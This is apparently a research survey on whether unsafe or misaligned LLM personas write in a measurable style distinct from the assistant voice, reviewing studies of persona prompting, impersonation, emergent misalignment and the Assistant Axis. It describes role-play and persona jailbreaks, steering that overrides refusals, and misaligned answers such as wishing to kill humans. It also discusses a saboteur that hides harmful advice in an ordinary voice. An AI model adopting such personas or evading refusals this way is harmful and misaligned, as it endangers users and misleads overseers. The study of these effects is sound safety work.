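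Personas could differ more than these scores show. Across the five agents, separation rose with the length of the conversation (correlation 0.79), though five agents are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. Stylistic rates kept their advantage over adjectives when the researchers cut every sample to as little as 150 characters. The study compared customers only with one another, so it doesn't show how far any of them was from the model's default voice.

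### The pull of the assistant voice

Both the stylistic rates and the rules against assistant behaviour helped separate the customers. When the researchers removed the rules from GPT-5 mini's prompts, its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.52, compared with 0.45 for adjectives in the same test. They also measured the rank correlation between the customers' order on each feature and the order set by the instructions, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.18 with adjectives, 0.49 with rates alone and 0.62 with rates and rules.

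Rates alone therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement in following the instructions, but only a third of the improvement in separation. GPT-5 mini hedged more when its instructions called for hedging, but the rest of its prose stayed much the same from customer to customer. The researchers attribute this sameness to the helpful-assistant voice, which is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the prose with a sample of default-voice text.

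The features that improved most were ones an assistant rarely uses. For acronyms, GPT-5 mini's rank correlation rose from 0 with adjectives to 0.84 with the full stylistic description. For words in capitals, it rose from −0.13 to 0.49, so with adjectives alone, the customers who should have used the most capitals tended to use fewer. For politeness, which an assistant already shows, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.74. The generated text could be stilted, with "um" appearing predictably at the start of sentences.

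*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured persona collapse, which means that the personas a model plays are less varied, as a group, than real people. *Back in Style* cites it as evidence that personas slide back towards the assistant voice, which it didn't measure. The study tested eight models on three tasks, and none matched the human reference. Their personas clustered together, covered only a small part of the human range, or varied in ways that people don't. Creating more personas with the same model didn't help, and fine-tuning for personas made the group narrower. In the Qwen3 family, collapse persisted from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

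The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated differences in traits far beyond those found among people. Such a model might write villains that are easy to tell from its default voice but that all sound alike. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* provides better evidence that personas slide back towards the default, because its sarcastic and cold personas softened over 100 turns. A study that samples only first replies could therefore overestimate how distinct a persona is in a long conversation.

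### Imitating a particular person

When a model imitates a real writer, researchers can compare the result with that writer's other texts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. For one reviewer at a time, they gave six models three reviews totaling about 2,100 words and asked for a new review of a different type of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

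LUAR, the style embedding trained on Reddit users, was used to measure how close each imitation came to its target's style. Two human-written reviews lay 0.20 apart on average if they had the same author and 0.37 if they had different authors. An imitation passed if it lay less than 0.265 from the target's reviews. Only 2.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's imitations and 1.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's passed, and none from GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 did. GPT 5.2's imitations lay 0.45 from their targets on average, which is further apart than reviews by two different people typically are.

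Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 percent of the time, but largely by copying. Its imitations contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the example reviews, and 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Comparing two sets of reviews by each real author turned up 58 matches. A jailbreak prompt that includes samples of a villain's speech could also lead a model to copy, so a researcher should check for reused sentences before describing the result as a new style.

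*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* reports that GPT-4o, an older model, failed similarly when rewriting emails, text messages and tweets in other people's styles. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations. Three of the six worked on text with the content words masked, so GPT-4o also failed to match function words and grammar. Elaborate prompts did no better overall than a single sentence of instructions, even when they assigned the model a role, listed linguistic features to copy, or had it draft several versions and vote for the best.

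Part of the reason was that GPT-4o reused words and phrases less than people do, so its imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the writers they were meant to match. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 percent higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for real emails by the wrong person. LUAR may therefore have been partly detecting machine-written text instead of measuring resemblance to the target.

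Prompted models do better in some genres. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had models write new versions of texts by 400 ordinary authors. The models received a summary of each text, either alone or with five examples of the author's writing. A verification model then checked whether the new text and the original appeared to have the same author. The table gives the share of new texts that passed this check, as a range across the four models that the researchers tested both with and without examples.

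| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Online forums | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high scores for news and email overstate how well the models imitated an author's style, as a comparison of the two columns shows. With no examples of the author's style, the models' news stories already passed at least 93 percent of the time, presumably because the verification model responded to the shared content and genre. Adding examples raised the scores by 2 to 4 points for news, about 11 for email, and roughly 6 to 13 for forums and blogs. These gains measure how far the examples moved the models' writing towards an author better than the totals do. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little further difference.

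The failures of simple prompting don't set a limit on what a model can write, because more strategic methods can succeed. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025), who used open models to attack authorship verification systems. The attacks' highest success rates were 78 percent for impersonating someone and 92 percent for hiding a text's real author.

### Habits that survive a change of role

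If a model keeps its own habits when it imitates people, a classifier should be able to recognise the model whichever reviewer it is copying. Gupta and Ishihara tested this on the reviews by all six models and by people, training classifiers on texts connected with some of the reviewers and testing them on texts connected with others. A classifier using single words and word pairs identified the source, one of the six models or a person, 87 percent of the time, and one using LUAR's vectors did equally well. Most of its errors were between GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Pro or involved Gemini, whose copying made its texts look human.

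Many of the words most useful to the classifier were common ones, such as "the", "it", "I've" and "don't", which fits the idea that models fail to adjust their function words. But several contractions appear twice in the list of top features. The most likely explanation is that the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, some of the classifier's success came from typography. Researchers comparing a model's two voices should convert all apostrophes and quotation marks to one form before the comparison, and test typography separately.

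Dietrich's *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) examined the reverse case, in which different models play the same role. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large all assessed political statements under the same instructions for an analyst role. Dietrich trained a small classifier to identify the model from its assessments of 55 statements and tested it on assessments of 24 new ones, with texts from two other models as an "unknown" class. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.978 out of a maximum of 1.

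Each model was still recognisable when writing as a political analyst, but a political analyst's register is close to that of an assistant's ordinary explanations, and GPT-5.2 used the stock phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost everywhere. The 100 reviewers are a stronger test because the models had to write as many different people. Neither study included the models' default voices, so the habits that persisted may appear in every role, or only when a model is asked for a review or an analysis.

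A researcher could train a classifier to identify models from text in their default voices, then test it on text written in their unsafe personas. High accuracy would mean that much of the default voice remains in the persona. If the classifier failed this test but could identify the models after training on other unsafe-persona text, each model would have a recognisable style in its unsafe persona that differs from its default style.

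### The style that post-training adds

Post-training partly shapes the default voice, so a persona may differ from it just by losing what post-training added. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of that addition in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces, and kept only continuations about as long as the originals. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'.

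Part of the gap came from the prompt format, because the post-trained models received chat messages and the base models received plain text. When three of the post-trained models also received plain text, Pangram still flagged their continuations 31 to 90 percentage points more often than the base models'. A second measure supports this finding, since in all five genres the post-trained models' continuations had less word-for-word overlap than the base models' with a large collection of text from before 2023.

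Anand and colleagues then looked for this style in the models' activations. As in steering, they subtracted one set of average activations from another at each layer, and rescaled the result to a length of 1:

v = (post-trained average − base average) / ‖post-trained average − base average‖

While the post-trained model wrote new text, they removed the part of each activation x that lay along this direction:

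x′ = x − (x · v) v

The direction v was estimated from 25 examples and taken from the layer where removing it lowered Pangram's detection rate the most. On 500 new prompts, removing v lowered the rate by 73 to 98 points in seven of the 11 models, by 36 points in Mistral 7B, and by less than 10 in the other three. In a test on four models, removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. The edited models wrote more directly and used fewer headings and lists. An automatic judge rated their text as more fluent and relevant than the base models' text but less so than the unedited models', so removing v takes away some of the model's competence along with its style.

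A 98-point drop in a detector's verdicts doesn't necessarily mean the style changed much, since the detector may have relied on only a few habits. Measuring Burrows' Delta between the edited and unedited texts would show how far the writing moved.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that post-training is the cause. The study counts 24 markers, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divides each marker's rate in a model's output by its rate in human text. Across 13 models, semicolons appeared at about 3 percent of the human rate, and headings at about 170 times the human rate on average. The overall difference between base and post-trained models, tested in four pairs, was not statistically significant.

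That test was too weak to show that post-training has no effect. The average ratio fell slightly in one pair but more than doubled in the other three, rising from 8 to 105 in one of them. With only 24 markers, a single extreme value, such as one model's constant use of headings, can make a large average difference non-significant. Mahapatra's alternative hypothesis is still useful. People mostly ask models for explanations, and human explanations also have more headings and lists than other writing. Some of the default voice may therefore be the usual style of explanations, which a model would drop when it started a monologue or a story.

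Researchers could use the editing method as a control in studies of unsafe personas. They would remove the post-training direction from a model, ask it ordinary questions, and measure how far its answers are from the default voice. If an unsafe persona is no further from the default voice than these answers are, it may be little more than the loss of assistant habits, especially if its texts are also close to the edited model's, but a persona that is much further away must have features of its own.

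### What to expect from an unsafe persona

At the low end, an unsafe persona could have no measurable style of its own. Adjectives barely separated the customers in most models, and political personas in *LLMpedia* left function words almost unchanged. A jailbreak that describes the model as "ruthless" or "unrestricted" without specifying a writing style might produce harmful instructions in ordinary assistant prose.

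The upper end of the range is harder to estimate. With detailed stylistic instructions and a ban on assistant habits, the best AUC was 0.67, but this is an average over 28 pairs of customers, some of whom resembled each other. A theatrical villain and a default assistant are a single, strongly contrasting pair, so their AUC could be much higher, perhaps approaching 1.0 with long blocks of text. The imitation studies suggest a limit on how completely the voice changes, so a prompted villain will probably keep some of its model's habits in common words, contractions and punctuation.

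Fine-tuning could take a persona beyond that limit because it changes the model itself. Sun and colleagues could almost perfectly tell apart two copies of one base model that had been fine-tuned on different models' replies. For a fine-tuned persona, the style of the training answers would matter more than the wording of any prompt.

A prompted persona's style may well depend more on its instructions than on how harmful the persona is. GPT-5 mini's AUC went from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers changed only how they described the same eight customers, none of whom was dangerous. A pirate persona with detailed instructions about slang, exclamations and sentence length could easily be further from the default voice than a poisoner described in three adjectives.

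None of these studies varied harmfulness while holding the stylistic instructions fixed. Doing so would require a villain and a harmless character, such as a strict judge. Each would be described once with adjectives and once with a list of stylistic rates that is the same for both characters, and all four resulting personas would answer the same harmless questions. If the villain were further from the default voice than the judge under both kinds of description, and the result held for other pairs of characters, something about the unsafe role would be changing the style. If only the kind of description mattered, a large distance would mainly reflect how the prompt's writer wanted the villain to talk.

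## Whether unsafe behaviour comes from a separate character

If a prompt asks for a villain, the prompt can explain a villainous style. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain because nobody asks for a character. In the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, the training data consisted only of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why fine-tuning can make a model behave unsafely. Fine-tuning may switch on a character the model already knew, undo the model's post-training, damage its ability to keep characters apart, or spread harmful behaviour to questions that resemble the training data. Their studies measured misbehaviour, word probabilities or activations, but not style, so what each explanation implies for style is an inference.

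Most of these studies ask the model a few open-ended questions many times and have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They typically count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also requires the answer to fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning. This excludes, for example, reckless tips for making money quickly from a model trained on risky financial advice, because the model learned to give such tips in training.

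Low rates of misalignment need little explanation, since fine-tuning on harmless but odd material can produce them. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, found that 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study had found 4.0 percent after training on insecure code.

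### A character learned before fine-tuning

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters from pre-training who would give such advice, because strengthening them makes the training answers more probable. Those characters also have other bad habits, which then appear in answers on every subject.

The OpenAI researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a network that broke the model's activations into 2.1 million features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, chose 1,000 candidates, and steered the model with each. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

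The "toxic persona" feature, which can make GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, ranked first. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misaligned answers. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, although the behavioural tests found no misalignment.

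Further support came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding bad advice also caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the reward strengthened something already in the model. In their written reasoning, some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. Reinforcement learning would be especially useful for studying style because it provides no training answers whose style the model could copy.

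*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent. Steering Gemma 3 with a single feature, which the researchers labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", produced a rate of 62 percent. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language. In Qwen, however, steering with the best feature produced a rate of 16 percent, compared with 27 percent from fine-tuning.

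The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and angry blog posts. Features related to sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject. The companies haven't released the models' real pre-training data, so these documents show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

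Fine-tuning on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs inspired by random documents. One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one.

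If a single learned character produces the harmful answers, they should share a voice whatever the topic. A classifier trained to separate unsafe from default answers about health should also work on answers about travel. But the steering results suggest more than one voice. On the same prompt, three features in Gemma 2 produced a declaration of world domination, a lecture on how men and women should behave, and a call for collective action. In the OpenAI study, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, which instead activated a feature for understatement. Several characters are a more plausible explanation than one. If so, each fine-tuned model might have a consistent voice that other fine-tuned models don't share.

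A fine-tuned model may also sound less like a villain than a steered one. In one example, fine-tuning completely changed the content of an answer but hardly changed its format. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a numbered list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model also gave a numbered list, but it began with freelance work.

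*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides better evidence for something shared across topics. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, by how far each pushed the activations in a misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies.

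Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 51 to 13 percent for finance, 42 to 11 percent for sports, and 39 to 23 percent for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. But Haseeb and Tahir warn that their misaligned direction may also reflect the content or style of the answers. All three training sets consist of advice, so the shared heads may relate as much to giving advice as to misalignment.

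### Reversion towards the base model

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes what post-training added and brings back the base model's tendencies, while teaching the model little that is new. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code.

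In the original experiment, a misaligned model asked to make a wish said it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The assistant gave this answer a very low probability. The base model and the fine-tuned model gave it much higher probabilities, which followed a similar pattern from word to word. After "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured words such as "help" and "provide", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included words such as "control" and "erase".

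Giordani found a direction in activation space from the base model to the assistant, much as Anand and colleagues did, using the first 64 tokens of answers containing insecure code. Along this direction, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the assistant in the early layers and moved gradually towards the base model in deeper layers.

These results suggest that unsafe text should move towards the base model's style. It should be less predictable and have fewer of the assistant's usual features, such as headings and lists. It should also vary more, because a base model has no fixed voice.

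But a measurement along one direction can make a model look more like its base than it is. Suppose that **b** is the shift in word rates from the default voice to the base model, in z-scores, and **u** is the shift from the default voice to the unsafe persona. Then

share of the way to the base = (u · b) / (b · b)

share of the squared shift explained = (u · b)² / [(u · u) × (b · b)]

In an invented example with three words, let the shift from the default voice to the base model be b = (2, −1, 0) and the shift from the default voice to the unsafe persona be u = (1, −1, 3), where the last number is for "I". The unsafe persona has moved 60 percent of the way to the base model, but that movement accounts for only 16 percent of its squared shift. Most of the shift is a rise in "I", which the base model doesn't share. A stylometric study should report both percentages.

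The OpenAI researchers' results also count against a simple version of the reversion explanation. They repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This model already gave some harmful answers, scoring 7 percent on their test, but only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model. Losing safety training can't explain this, because the model never had any, but losing other assistant training still could, since the model had learned to be helpful.

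Giordani acknowledges that some of the evidence does not prove causation. One experiment also fits the idea that models learn about character. It compared insecure code with the same code requested for teaching purposes, which the original study had found harmless as training data. Although the answers were identical, the two sets would have pushed the model's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions. The model was evidently learning about the purpose of the answer as well as its wording.

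### A weakened ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They stress that this could happen alongside a shift to a darker character. The persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit* is a different problem, found in ordinary models.

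Researchers asked models to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values. The models answered each item ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared four original models with copies fine-tuned on insecure code and copies fine-tuned on secure code.

Harmful fine-tuning pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The characters also repeated their own answers less consistently. The score for this consistency fell by 75 percent on average after harmful training and by 60 percent after harmless training, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning on code, whether harmful or not.

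A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the change. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable fall on a test of general knowledge. On a simple task of looking up numbers in a table, all three versions of GPT-4o answered correctly 300 times out of 300.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of the large Qwen3 model as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the characters effectively varied along:

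participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one independent direction. The ratio is 10 if the characters vary equally along ten directions, and 1 if they vary along only one. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5 percent lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after harmless training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a point. Moving every character by the same amount towards a villain would leave the ratio unchanged, so such a shift can't explain the drop. However, the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

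The questionnaire answers are another argument against the idea that the misaligned models are simply playing a villain. When Costa and Vicente had the original models play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness.

This explanation predicts an unstable writing style rather than a second voice. Answers to the same question should differ more from one another, and a harmless character such as a librarian should sound less consistent from one answer to the next. Just as the ratings became polarised, the prose might use more words like "always" and "never" and fewer like "perhaps". It is less clear how the differences between characters would change. The gaps between the characters' average ratings grew by 70 percent on average, so exaggerated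 characters could become easier to tell apart even as each became less consistent.

### Harm that spreads by similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads like anything else a model learns, most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they chose 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and measured how far these were from the average activation for the harmful training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were.

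Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers grouped prompts of similar distance, up to 20 at a time, and reported the layer with the best result, so distance would probably predict the answer to a single prompt less well. The pattern appeared across many layers, however.

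Misalignment depended on format as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. The internal directions also depended on format. In one model, the misaligned directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those learned from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

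This is strong evidence against the idea that all misaligned models share one direction for evil. It also means that the heads Haseeb and Tahir found may be specific to the advice format, since all their training sets used it.

Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that had simply been told to be evil. The table shows the results for four models on a broader set of prompts.

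| How the model became evil | Average evil score (0–100) | Average correlation with distance | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 17.5 | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The averages support this, but the results for one model, Olmo, don't. Its correlation was −0.66 when it was told to be evil, slightly stronger than the −0.65 after fine-tuning. More importantly, a character doesn't have to appear equally often on every question. Fine-tuning might teach a model to adopt a villainous character on questions that resemble the training data, as the fish recipes did in Dubiński and colleagues' work. The correlation shows where harmful answers appear,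 but not whether they share a voice.

If style spreads in the same way, unsafe answers should resemble the fine-tuning answers most on questions similar to the fine-tuning questions, and less as the questions become less similar. A model trained on brisk financial tips should answer mortgage questions briskly and poetry questions in something closer to its default voice. If a separate character had taken over completely, its style would differ from the default voice equally on both topics.

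### Learning a style without the harm

A model can learn a harmful tendency and a style from the same answers and then express them separately. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) took 18,447 examples of harmful medical, financial and sports advice and made four more versions of the answers, one each in German, capitals, Shakespearean English and rhyming verse, without changing the questions. For example, one Shakespearean answer to a saver includes the advice "Thou shouldst consider investing in cryptocurrency".

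The researchers wanted a model to keep the style without the harm. They first trained an open 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents about a special token. According to these documents, AI systems may misbehave when the token appears in their instructions but behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the harmful advice with the token present and tested it without the token.

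In the main version, 21 percent of answers to new requests for advice were harmful, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same instructions but not the documents. The rates for other kinds of misalignment were 17 and 41 percent. The model still wrote in the styles it had learned, some more often than others. Putting the token back sharply increased harmful behaviour but made the styles only slightly more common.

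So a single cue can control harm much more strongly than style, which weakens any assumption that a model's harmful tendency and its manner of speaking must occur together. But the styles in this experiment were conspicuous, and the researchers detected them with a language detector, a check for capitals, and model judges. They didn't test whether harmful training also slightly changes the use of words such as "the" and "of". The separation was also incomplete, since telling the model in plain words that it was in "simulation mode" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21 to 43 percent.

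A useful extension would be to train matched controls on good advice written in the same styles. If the models trained on bad and good Shakespearean advice differed in the same function words as the two plain-English models did, harmfulness would seem to produce a style of its own. If the differences disappeared once the training answers matched in style, the unsafe persona's style would come mostly from those answers.

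### A four-way comparison

A researcher could test the four explanations together by comparing a misaligned model's writing with its original default voice, the base model's writing and villain fiction. Testing the similarity explanation would also require a sample of the fine-tuning answers.

The best starting point is an open model whose base version is also available. The original model should write both the good and the bad training answers in its default voice, much as GPT-4o wrote its own training answers in the OpenAI study. If a villainous voice then appeared in the fine-tuned model, it could not have come from the style of the training answers. All the models would answer the same harmless questions, on subjects both near to and far from the training data. Each question would have several wordings, because Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to a question could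 greatly change how evil the answers were.

The base model can answer the questions if each one is set in a dialogue for it to continue. Published villain fiction is mostly narrative and speech, so the comparison should also include answers that the original model writes when told to be a villain. If the unsafe texts resemble those answers but not the published fiction, the likeness may come from the model's own way of writing villains' speech.

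Differences in answer length can distort the comparison. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. Cutting the answers to equal lengths removes part of the problem. A statistical correction can also help. Desai and colleagues suspected that models seemed alike because many write densely, so they predicted each stylistic feature from six measures of density and recalculated Burrows' Delta from the residuals. A researcher could do the same with average sentence length or the share of text in lists instead of density.

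| Explanation | What unsafe texts should move towards | Variation among unsafe texts | Effect of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned character | Villain fiction | Low, if one character dominates | Little |
| Reversion | The base model | Higher than in the default voice | Little |
| Loss of distinct characters | Nothing in particular | High, in harmless roles too | Unclear |
| Similarity to training data | The fine-tuning answers | Depends on those answers | Strongest on similar topics |

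The misaligned model's good answers are worth analysing separately because they usually outnumber the bad ones. If a separate villain persona produces only the bad answers, the good ones should still be in the default voice. If the model has broadly lost the effects of post-training, the style of both good and bad answers should change. The matched control shows how much style change to expect from fine-tuning alone.

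### Results that would be ambiguous

If the unsafe persona's style moved towards both the base model and villain fiction, the result would be hard to interpret, because both use fewer assistant habits than the default voice and losing those habits brings a text closer to each. It would help to measure how much of the shift each explains, and to look at words that the two use differently. The edited models from Anand and colleagues would also be useful.

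High variation could mean that the model distinguishes less well between characters, that it has reverted to the base model's wider range, or that it alternates between an assistant and a villain. Alternation should produce two clusters of answers. A researcher could test the first explanation by asking the model to play a librarian and a pirate many times and checking whether each character is less consistent than in the matched control.

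Finding no change in style would not rule out a hidden character. A saboteur who wants people to trust bad advice has good reason to sound like an ordinary assistant, and subtly harmful training answers are full of bad advice. If those answers were in the default voice, the similarity explanation would also predict no change in style. Reinforcement learning wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the reward could favour bad advice in an ordinary voice.

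A close match between the unsafe model's style and the fine-tuning answers would be hard to interpret if the researcher used only one training set, because a villainous character could also learn the style of those answers. Training on answers in two different styles would show how much of the model's voice comes from the answers. If a villainous manner remained in both cases, especially on topics far from the training data, copying the answers' style would not explain it well on its own.

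## Whether a more distinct unsafe persona means a more vulnerable model

A link between distinct unsafe personas and vulnerability could take three forms. Models with the most distinct unsafe personas might have the highest attack success rates. Within one model, the personas furthest from the default voice might give the most harmful answers. Across conversations, a model might become more likely to give a harmful answer as its writing moves away from its default voice.

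Evidence for one form isn't evidence for the others. Suppose two models each play a mild villain and a theatrical one, with these invented results.

| Model and persona | Distance from default voice | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, mild villain | 1 | 10% |
| Model A, theatrical villain | 2 | 30% |
| Model B, mild villain | 3 | 5% |
| Model B, theatrical villain | 4 | 15% |

Within each model, the villain further from the default voice is more dangerous. But Model B's villains are further from its default voice than Model A's are from its own, and Model B's average attack success rate is only half as high. Comparing the two models would therefore suggest that distinctness goes with safety, the opposite of the pattern within each model.

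The evidence on all three is indirect, because no study appears to have tested them with a measure of writing style.

### Arguments for and against a link

Refusing harmful requests is one of the assistant's habits, along with courtesy and tidy headings. A model that easily takes on a character without those habits may stop refusing too, and the distinctness of the character's voice would then indicate how much of the assistant's behavior the model had dropped. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), wrapping harmful requests in role-play sharply reduced refusals in all four models tested.

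Fine-tuning results provide further support. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training two open models on answers written in an evil character. The models became more susceptible to prompts that suited this character, even though the prompts contained no role-play keywords or explicit unsafe requests. The researchers also found overlapping activation patterns behind the models' general misbehaviour and these jailbreaks. They measured judged traits and activations rather than writing style, so the evil character's prose may or may not have been distinctive.

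The main argument against a link is that a model can give a harmful answer in its usual voice. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in the models' activations that predicted which tasks they preferred. Steering Gemma 3 27B along this direction overrode its refusals of harmful requests. On open-ended questions, the same steering made an evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was, so a model can apparently lose its refusals without taking on an evil persona.

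A jailbreak may bring harmful and harmless replies closer together. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared embeddings of safe and unsafe replies with and without a logic-based jailbreak. The jailbreak reduced the distance between them in most models but increased it in GPT-4o. Safe and unsafe replies usually remained further from each other than from replies of their own kind. These embeddings reflect meaning as well as style, but the result suggests that a successful attack doesn't have to produce an unusual voice.

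### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on personas within a model. They measured how far the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from their default state. They computed what they call the Assistant Axis in five steps.

1. They compiled 275 roles, such as lawyer, bard and ghost, with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions for all of them.
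2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the questions as its usual self.
3. A judge model identified the replies that expressed the role, and separated those that fully adopted it from those that still identified the speaker as an AI.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a role's replies to get one vector for each role.
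5. They averaged the vectors of the fully adopted roles and subtracted the result from the average for the default assistant.

A reply's position along this axis, called its projection, measures how assistant-like the model's activations were while writing it. The axis is also similar to the direction along which the role vectors varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The default assistant lay almost at one end of that direction, near roles such as reviewer and consultant. Bards, ghosts and hermits were towards the other end.

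The researchers then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigned a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received only the question. Personas can clearly make a model much less safe. But the prompts were designed to assign compliant characters, so these rates don't show how much of the increase came from leaving the assistant's role and how much came from adopting a harmful one.

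In a second experiment, the researchers used a much wider range of roles, combining all 275 with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and calculated the share of harmful answers. That share tended to be larger when the first reply was further from the assistant's end of the axis, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the share (the square of the correlation). The openings provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each role appears in ten of them.

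The kind of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end very rarely preceded harm. Closeness to the assistant was therefore a fairly good sign of safety, but replies far from it could precede either harmful or harmless answers. A single correlation describes this pattern poorly, so a study of style should plot its results in case they show the same pattern.

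### From activations to writing style

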